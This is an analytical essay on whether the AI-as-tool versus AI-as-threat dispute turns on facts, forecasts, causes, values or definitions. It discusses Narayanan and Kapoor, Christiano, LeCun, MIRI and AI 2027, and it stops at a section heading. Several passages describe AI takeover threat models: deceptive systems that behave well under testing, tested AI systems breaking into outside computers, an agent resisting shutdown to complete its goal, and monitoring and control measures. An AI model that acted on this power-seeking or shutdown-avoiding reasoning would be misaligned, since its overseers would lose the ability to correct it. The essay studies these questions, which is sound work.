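# Is the Dispute over AI as Tool or Threat about Facts, Timescales or Definitions of Intelligence?

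## The dispute and the ways people can disagree

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating, writing software or proving theorems. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about what it will become. According to the Tool view, AI is and can remain a technology under human control, however much it changes the economy. According to the Threat view, AI is on course to pursue its own aims and to be too capable for people to stop.

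Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor set out the Tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a widely read paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they think this will require neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" allows for large effects, but they expect those effects to take decades, as firms and institutions slowly learn to use AI. Their slogan combines a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat the technology, so a critic can accept the description and reject the prediction.

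Paul Christiano takes the other side. He helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he said that if development continues as fast as possible, an "AI takeover" within three years is "something like a coin flip" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He means a world in which AI systems with goals are in control, as humans are today, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate after whom the lectures are named, explained the worry by telling the audience that being intelligent and wanting what people want are very different things.

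Plenty of people hold parts of both views. Great benefits and great danger are compatible, and the Threat view depends on AI being useful, because a system too weak to do valuable work could hardly take over. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They all expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet and thought its spread through the economy generally good. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably do what people intend, and that nobody should give current systems control of anything critical. After a run of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems under test attacked outside computers, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admitted that they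 had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, given the right investment and policy. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, go further and treat the benefits as dependent on people keeping meaningful agency. Optimism about AI is therefore a poor guide to which view someone holds, because the two views differ over control.

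### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Nobody has settled how wide the range must be or which people the AI must match. The Asterisk essay avoids the problem by setting a high bar, "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in all relevant fields. Christiano described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, as AI "much better than humans at almost everything". Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

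An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. For example, a program that compares flights to Paris, picks one and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only lists the flights is not much of one.

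Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers or users intend. According to the same glossary, the word also covers goals and values, though current work leans towards behaviour. People can observe a system's behaviour but have to infer its goals. In Field's report, Hinton complains that a system trained by current methods may give answers people like without pursuing the goals they had in mind.

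An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. An AI takeover is not quite the same. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, but he would call it the end of human self-determination even if everyone lived.

### Five kinds of premise

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) classify what podcast guests say about AI by sorting the premises of their arguments into five kinds. A premise can state how things are now, how they will be, what leads to what, what a word means, or what is good. This helps because each kind of disagreement has its own remedy. For example, people need data to settle how many people use a product, but data can't settle a difference in values, which may need a bargain between the parties.

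Some of the dispute is about present facts, such as how quickly people are adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, discuss a study in which 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most of the adults using AI did so rarely, and their total use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by intensity of use. Data on hours of use can resolve this question.

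Forecasts are factual claims about the future, but waiting to see whether they come true is a poor way to settle this dispute. Christiano told Patel that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and a year without superintelligence would not refute that. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, which is a long time to withhold judgement. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence in the long run, also objects that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, so waiting for the answer could be fatal if he is right.

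A causal claim is about what would happen if something else did. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that a personal AI assistant will work like a spam filter and stop manipulative AI messages before they reach its owner. To resolve a disagreement over such a claim, researchers can run an experiment whose result the two sides predict differently. They could give volunteers this kind of assistant, expose them to a persuasive AI, and measure how many change their minds. Yampolskiy argues that a system able to rewrite itself can always store pieces of its code elsewhere, so no guarantee about it will last. This causal claim is harder to test, because experiments on today's systems are relevant only if future systems resemble them.

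Disagreements over definitions can be resolved by restating each side's claims in shared terms, and claims about "control" badly need this. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which suggests that he means control guaranteed to last forever. LeCun calls the dangers manageable through gradual development and countermeasures, which is a much weaker standard. Air travel meets LeCun's standard but not Yampolskiy's, because planes still crash. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that writing on the loss of control over AI often leaves "control" undefined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and expert opinion on the likelihood of this varies greatly. Some of that variation may arise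 because experts are picturing different events.

Whether a risk is "acceptable" depends partly on values. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano, on joining OpenAI's board, wrote that he did not think the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to "an acceptable level". Two people could both put that risk at 10% and still disagree over whether faster medical progress justifies taking it. Such a disagreement calls for negotiation, or a partial political settlement that lets both sides keep their values.

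Real arguments mix different kinds of disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compare the views of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about causal questions, such as whether the gains will go mostly to a few people and whether displaced workers will recover without help from policy. They also disagree about values, including whether the transition is desirable given the instability it would cause and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for policy action. Evidence could in principle settle the causal questions without resolving the disagreement about values.

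### When the quarrel is over a word

Differences of definition cause extra trouble because people often mistake them for disagreements about the world. The philosopher William James gives the classic example in his lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). A man walks round a tree trying to see a squirrel clinging to the trunk, but the squirrel moves too and keeps the trunk between them. James's camping companions were evenly split on whether the man goes round the squirrel. James told them that it depended on what they meant by "going round". The man does go round the squirrel if they meant being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if they meant being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. James concluded that in any serious dispute, some practical difference must follow from one side's being right.

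David Chalmers turned this sort of diagnosis into a method in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. Because people are bad at saying what they mean by a word, his test doesn't require them to define it. Instead, the parties stop using the word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word; if they don't, it was very probably verbal. For example, people arguing about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree about whether he used the knife without using the word "murderer". It is hard to find any similar disagreement in an argument about Pluto once the word "planet" is banned.

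President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the most advanced AI should be called "super intelligence" (Sinha 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Someone who uses the word this way will say that superintelligence already exists, and someone who uses it as Christiano does will deny it. If they stop using the word, the two may agree about every model on the market. They may also discover a real dispute that the word had hidden, about whether people could shut down a system that outperformed them at almost everything.

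Chalmers acknowledges that the test has limits. Many disputes are partly verbal, and a replacement sentence may contain another ambiguous word, in which case one bans that word too and repeats the test. Some words may have no substitute. If a language's only moral term were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements but would not resolve them. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. "Intelligence" is probably not one of them, since the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* replaces it with the "ability to accomplish goals".

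Verbal disputes can be worth having. Courts have to decide what a word in a statute or contract covers, and a treaty restricting superintelligence would have to define the term. Loaded words also influence people, and Sinha argues that the vocabulary of AI misdirects public concern.

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Calling a dispute merely verbal is therefore a serious charge. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (2021) puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who makes it against philosophers, because philosophers choose their words with care. The charge is more plausible against podcast guests, who choose their words less carefully, but it still needs an argument.

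### Cruxes, and the answers missing from the question

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. Chalmers has a similar idea. He treats a small dispute as part of a larger one if agreeing on the small question, whichever way, would lead reasonable parties to agree on the large one. Most of the questions people argue about are not cruxes. For example, someone can lose an argument over the adoption of personal computers without changing their opinion of AI.

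A better candidate for the crux is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* group expects this loop to begin within two to ten years and to remove the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted on whether it is a crux for them too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) maintained that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. The Asterisk essay quotes them conceding that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave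 self-improvement as the example.

Even so, the argument would not end if a company announced that it had automated its research. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether the resulting systems still had to learn from slow contact with the real world. The main disagreement is about what self-improvement would cause, and if they are right about that, the date it arrives matters much less.

The usual accounts of the dispute tend to leave out disagreements about causes. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* lists timelines, capabilities and risks as the usual points of disagreement, and aims to get beyond disagreements over definitions. "Facts, timescales or definitions" is a similar list, and it also omits causes and values. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is a causal framework, and that anyone who shares it already subscribes to the thesis. A person could accept that AI's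 abilities will grow very fast and still agree with them, on the ground that abilities do harm or good only once people use them. Another person could agree with Christiano about every probability and still want to press on with AI for its benefits.

The question therefore has at least five possible answers, and the right one may differ between pairs of people. Chalmers insists that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or substantive depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about. Two engineers arguing over "AI is only a tool" could be disagreeing about a word, while Narayanan and Christiano could be disagreeing about the future when they argue over the same sentence.

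## The case that AI is a tool people can control

Narayanan and Kapoor have worked out the Tool view more fully than anyone else. In their causal framework, many steps separate an improvement in AI from any effect on society. People can intervene at most of those steps, so the two worry less about how fast AI's abilities grow than about how people deploy them. Some of their admirers missed the distinction between AI's progress and its effects. Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people, which the two found strange because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving, only that its effects would come slowly even if it improved fast.

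They offer one argument for slow economic change and a largely separate one for safety, and a reader can accept either without the other. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary measures.

### Why the effects come slowly

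The economic argument divides progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model, and innovation turns them into products, such as a coding assistant. People then start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. In a keynote lecture in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan said that this last stage takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

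Narayanan compares the adoption of AI to that of electricity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one, kept the rest of the building as it was, and gained little. The gains came some 40 years later, after owners realised they could send power wherever they wanted it and rebuilt their factories around the production line. They also had to hire, train and manage workers differently. He thinks firms hoping to drop an AI agent into a human worker's job are making the same mistake as the owners who changed only the engine.

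Caution slows the adoption of AI further where errors can do serious harm. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that Epic built to predict sepsis. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had used information from after the event it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

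Some learning is also inherently slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But each round took place on roads with people on them, and the process took more than two decades.

The AI Futures Project team, who wrote *AI 2027*, reply that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot today. The *AI 2027* scenario requires rapid adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, but not by hospitals.

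This is a good objection, and the stages answer only part of it. They explain why a doctor with a chatbot is a long way from a reorganised health service. They explain much less about an AI company that uses its own models to do research, since it has few regulators to satisfy and plenty of expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate study. They are open about this exclusion, but it leaves a large gap in a general case for human control.

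### What a test score leaves out

People who expect sudden change often point to AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks measure progress in methods and tell us little about usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers disagree about the right strategy, so nobody can grade it with an answer key. In general, tasks that are easier to grade tend to be less like professional work. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build the actual product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions.

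Narayanan's team has since tried to measure reliability, one of the missing ingredients. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on seven tasks in ten, so a firm can give it those seven. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. The team found that agent benchmarks didn't distinguish these two cases, so it measured whether agents behave consistently, keep working after small changes in their surroundings, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can repair. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

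The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between benchmark scores and real work. In the joint Asterisk essay, it disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the size of that gap, and it regards some benchmarks of AI research tasks as important evidence that AI will soon automate that research. Narayanan and Kapoor already expected AI to beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so such results would not contradict their view.

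Even if they are right about benchmarks, that supports the economic argument much more than the safety one. An unreliable agent makes a poor employee, but it can still do harm, for example by occasionally deleting a company's database.

### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their safety argument by separating ability, which they call "capability", from power, because the word "intelligence" tends to blur the two. Ability is the capacity to solve a given task correctly, and power is the capacity to change one's surroundings. The fear of losing control then involves two steps. Growing ability gives AI power, and AI with power acts against people. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those who hold the Threat view see no hope of blocking the first step, so they focus on the second by trying to make AI want the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities may grow indefinitely,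 but they would block the first step by keeping that growth from giving AI power.

The 2025 follow-up essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that ability belongs to the AI system, but power depends on the environment that people build around it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by its abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by what its access lets it do, such as order materials and direct experiments. People could build a system with those abilities and deny it that access.

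Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will leave people far behind. Our brains differ little from those of our distant ancestors, but we can alter the climate and they could not, because we have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as one more tool, so the comparison that matters to them is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI alone comes out ahead. They grant exceptions where speed is decisive, such as chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they think such tasks are rare in real life, and that when one does arise, as in running a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and stay in charge of the whole system. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as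 elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project team answers the doubts about "intelligence" with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either (a long, thin snake could count as bigger or smaller than a person), but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. I think the parody succeeds against the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. It doesn't weaken the distinction between ability and power, which doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence.

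The potential number of AI workers is a more serious problem. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the normal-technology argument, points out that AI which only equalled the best people would still run at computer speed, and that a company could copy it a million times. People using AI could match a million such workers only by delegating to a million AI workers of their own, and it is unclear how much the people would then be contributing.

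AI systems can also gain power that people haven't given them. A system that is good enough at finding flaws in software can get into computers it has no permission to use, and a persuasive one might talk an employee out of a password. The AI systems that attacked outside computers during tests in 2026 used their ability to gain a little unauthorised power in this way. The distinction between ability and power therefore holds only as long as the barriers are good enough to stop a system from using one to gain the other.

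### Control without trusting the AI

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but they reject the two best-known methods as general solutions. Training a model to behave well leaves safety decisions to the model. Having a person approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the firm loses business to a less careful rival.

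Many of the methods for controlling AI are ordinary engineering. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use. Monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves in ways its operators don't expect. Circuit breakers can stop a system that crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges stop trading in a crash. The principle of "least privilege", which comes from computer security, gives each program access only to what its job requires. Designers can make an agent's actions reversible, and they can use simpler, more dependable AI to monitor more capable systems. Companies can do all this and still use agents, whereas an older proposal for "tool AI" would have limited them to systems that only give advice.

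Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put an AI that takes its instructions too literally in charge of anything important. The stock example of such an AI is a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and seizes the world's resources to do so. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and send it back for redesign. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has handled less important ones.

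This argument is convincing for stupid machines but much less so for deceptive ones, which behave well during testing and misbehave once they have power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, which developers can address by looking inside the system, using other AI to catch it lying, and placing defences outside it. *AI 2027* agrees that such measures help with weaker AI but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Neither side can cite a trial of these measures on a superhuman system.

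Narayanan and Kapoor instead classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show it. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on course either to hit or to miss, and astronomers found out which by taking more measurements. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. The AI Futures Project team objects to setting up such a category and then giving the risks in it low priority. The objection seems fair, since a 2% chance of an asteroid strike is a reason to make more observations quickly.

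Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt these controls largely because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they expect regulation to do the rest. Their favourite example is self-driving cars. Waymo was careful and leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also give social media as a counterexample. Its harms were hard to trace to any product, competition pushed firms towards more aggressive recommendation algorithms, and regulators moved slowly. An AI that gradually acquires more access than it needs seems to me more like social media than like a self-driving car that crashes, and Kapoor and Narayanan's concession after the 2026 incidents also suggests this.

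In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan also say explicitly that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a firm before doing harm. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They would help defenders by, for instance, paying people to find flaws in hospital and power-grid software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think restrictions on who may have powerful models would gain a few months at most. Software that finds security flaws faster than any human has been freely available for years, they note, and it became a standard tool of defence, though they admit the transition was painful.

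*Lab vs. Life* reduces the position to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge even when it is tempting not to. Narayanan would probably accept the choice. In Seoul he said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and that preventing it will take hard political work. He was arguing that people can keep control, but he doesn't claim that they are guaranteed to.

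He still expects AI to do a great deal in the meantime. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him telling the interviewer Yascha Mounk that AI will take over any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the jobs that nobody can specify in advance, because of "unknown unknowns". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for AI that can replace people in much of what they do. That may be right, but it doesn't affect the argument about control.

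### Why strong AGI might need the outside world

The prediction depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's unusual claim that strong AGI, the kind that can do virtually everything people do, is a joint property of a system and its environment. On their view, a laboratory can't produce it just by making a model larger. It would have to emerge from a feedback loop with the real world, which would determine how fast it could develop.

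In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no laboratory test could show that a system meets this definition, because how well an AI does a job depends partly on what society lets it do. Whether it outperforms medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether it may run large experiments on patients. They say society won't allow that, so the AI can't do the researcher's job, whatever its abilities.

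That may be right about the definition, but we normally distinguish skill from permission. A surgeon who loses her licence, for example, still knows how to operate. Someone who fears AI wants to know what it could do if it ignored the rules, and learning that the rules prevent it from counting as AGI offers little comfort.

The other, more important idea is about causes. Some abilities may be impossible to acquire without practice in the world. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and firms guard their data. Nobody can learn how a drug affects thousands of patients without giving it to them and waiting, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait.

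The AI Futures Project team responds that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, whereas self-driving cars took decades because today's AI needs far more examples than a person does, and that it may not always need so many. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, so an AI that learned efficiently would already have plenty of contact with the world. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough will make AI learn efficiently at everything. I think their claim is strong for medicine and economic policy, where the experiments involve people, but weak for programming and much of AI research, where a computer can run the experiment and check the result. People who hold the Threat view expect the acceleration to begin in these last two fields.

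This is why Narayanan and Kapoor's admission about recursive self-improvement matters. They give a fuller version in *AGI is not a milestone*, where they say self-improvement might speed up progress in AI methods without limit and bring some sudden effects even if widespread adoption stayed slow, so they want early-warning systems for it. In the Asterisk essay, they go further and accept that the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade.

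In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI, but in July 2026 Narayanan said that self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory. He added that the term covers very different things. At the modest end, a model suggests changes to its own design, software tests them automatically, and the company keeps what works. At the ambitious end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects the near-term version to bring gains in things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which implies another. New medical treatments would still need trials lasting 10 to 15 years.

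The distinction is sensible, and it makes the view harder to refute. They originally didn't specify which version of self-improvement would count against them. After the Seoul lecture, presumably only the ambitious version would.

### LeCun's argument from design

Yann LeCun has said for years that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, but he denies that they will therefore want to be in charge. His case for the Tool view doesn't depend on slow adoption or on doubts about superintelligence.

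In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people seek dominance because they descend from social animals that competed for survival and rank. Intelligence helped those animals compete, but it didn't create their desire to win. In their view, AI has no such ancestry, and the engineers who decide what it is for have no reason to give it a desire for power. LeCun often compares a future with AI to having a staff of people smarter than oneself, as many politicians and professors already do.

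His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches a machine of this sort. It would use an internal model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, score each result against a set of costs, and choose the action with the lowest cost. Engineers would fix some of the costs so that learning could not alter them. In principle, they could set the cost of injuring a person so high that no success would outweigh it. LeCun also expects such machines to develop gradually, which would give engineers time to correct their mistakes, as they did with jet engines. If someone builds a malicious AI, he expects AI systems with more resources to counter it.

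Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the main objection to Yann LeCun's view in a public exchange in 2019. He argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. The robot needs only a goal and the ability to recognize what would interfere with it, not a survival instinct. LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that engineers can add terms to the objective that outweigh that reason.

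That is a good answer if engineers can write down an objective and have the machine pursue only that. The leading companies don't build AI this way. They train a language model on huge amounts of text, then adjust it with ratings and rewards, and no line of code specifies the finished model's objective. LeCun has argued that such models are not controllable, and at the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that pursues his alternative. He isn't worried about language models because he thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence, which is a separate claim from the one about design. If he is wrong about their limits, the argument from design won't apply to the first machines that surpass us.

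### AI as a cultural technology

Another group questions whether we should think of these systems as minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which allow people to use what other people know. A market price condenses the knowledge and wants of many buyers and sellers into one number, losing most of the detail. A large model condenses an enormous amount of text and pictures, and lets a user draw on it by asking. On this view, a chatbot is a new way of organising what humans have written, and because it is no more a mind than a library is, the question of when it will become a superior being is misplaced.

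The comparison shifts attention to the questions that earlier technologies of this kind raised, such as who gains, who loses, and which institutions have to change. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect AGI to dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. According to the summary of their essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, AGI offers no prospect of a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

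This account of where a language model's knowledge comes from is hard to fault, but it fits agents less well. When a company gives a model a goal, a set of software tools and permission to keep going until it finishes, the resulting system takes actions, some of which surprise its makers. Such a system could do harm even if all its knowledge comes from human culture.

The comparison also supports the Tool view less than it first appears to. Markets and bureaucracies are human creations with no minds of their own, yet people have spent centuries trying to control them, with mixed success. Financial crashes happen even though markets don't seek power. If AI is like them, we needn't worry about a hostile alien intelligence, but we can't conclude that anyone will be able to control it.

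## The case that AI is becoming a threat people cannot control

Markets are hard to control even though they have no plans of their own. People who hold the Threat view expect advanced AI to be much harder, because it will have plans and will be better at planning than the people trying to control it. The strongest version of their case has five premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems far more capable than people.
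2. These systems will act as agents that pursue goals over long periods.
3. Training will not reliably give them the goals their makers intend.
4. Most goals give a capable agent reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off or changing it.
5. People will not correct the failure in time.

If all five are true, AI systems end up pursuing their own aims and nobody can stop them.

Modest doubts about the premises add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all of them are true at only about 33%. Research leaders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads, are far more confident. In *The Problem*, they put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively. To reach that figure from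 these premises, they would have to be about 98% sure of each one.

### Far beyond human ability

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level. Human brains had to fit through the birth canal, whereas a company can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Once computers have learned to do a mental task, they have often passed the best humans quickly. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the board game Go and was better than any human player three days later.

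But Go is a favourable example, because a program can practise against itself, which it can't do in medicine or politics. Even in chess, programs reached master strength in the early 1980s but didn't beat the world champion in a match until 1997. And Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained people to keep up with AI in forecasting and persuasion, which would be useful skills for taking power.

But the premise doesn't require AI to be better than people at everything. An AI that was only average at cooking and poetry could be dangerous if it far surpassed people at hacking, strategy and AI research.

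### How AI research could speed itself up

Many people who hold the Threat view expect AI to surpass people quickly through recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company trains a model that is good at AI research. Copies of it write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. That model is a better researcher, so its successor arrives sooner.

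They measure the effect with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. Algorithms here are the methods that turn computing power into ability. The multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips, which account for about half of current progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how quickly the loop would run. They start with an AI that can do the job of the best human coder, only faster and more cheaply, and estimate how long people would need to reach each later stage with no help from AI and no extra computing power. Their central estimates are 4 years to an AI that can do the job of the best researcher (unless the first AI already can), 19 more to one that is vastly better than any researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence, for a total of 118 years.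 They also estimate how much each AI would speed up the work. The last column below shows the human time divided by the speed-up available when the step begins.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up at the start | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best coder to best researcher | 4 years | 5 times | 9.6 months |
| Best researcher to vastly better researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9.1 months |
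| Vastly better researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | 4.6 months |

On these figures, 118 years of research would take just under two years. If every AI sped up research only fivefold, as the first one does, the same work would take almost 24 years, so the loop matters far more than the initial speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast even less time, about one year, because they let the speed rise during each step.

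They already allow for some limits. An AI might write code 100 times faster than people do, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next, so the first speed-up is only fivefold. Computing power is also a limit, because researchers who think 30 times faster have a thirtieth as much of it for each hour of thought. Extrapolating from informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this cuts the gain from 30 times to about 7.

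A loop can also run fast but end soon. *AI 2027* gives the example of a training cost that human researchers have been halving every year. If research went 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research hit limits that people would have reached anyway in five to ten years.

The estimates are very uncertain. For the last step, Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human research. One of their methods implied that an AI researcher would speed up progress by a factor of 417. They thought this too high and settled on 25, roughly the result of two other methods, which relied on small surveys. They admit that the forecast depends heavily on intuition. In a later model, AI Futures (2025) expects a smaller speed-up before AI takes over coding completely.

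Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that a lack of real-world data would slow the loop down. Christiano argues in his interview with Patel that a system could train entirely inside a data centre and still become too capable for people to compete with or control. Both sides of the Asterisk essay agree that if AI automates only part of the research process, the other parts will hold it back, and progress will speed up without exploding. The loop therefore requires AI that can do nearly all of the research, including choosing which experiments are worth running.

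If the sceptics are right about the loop, the first premise could still come true, only more slowly. The slower pace would weaken the fifth premise more, because people would have longer to notice and fix their mistakes.

### Agents that pursue goals

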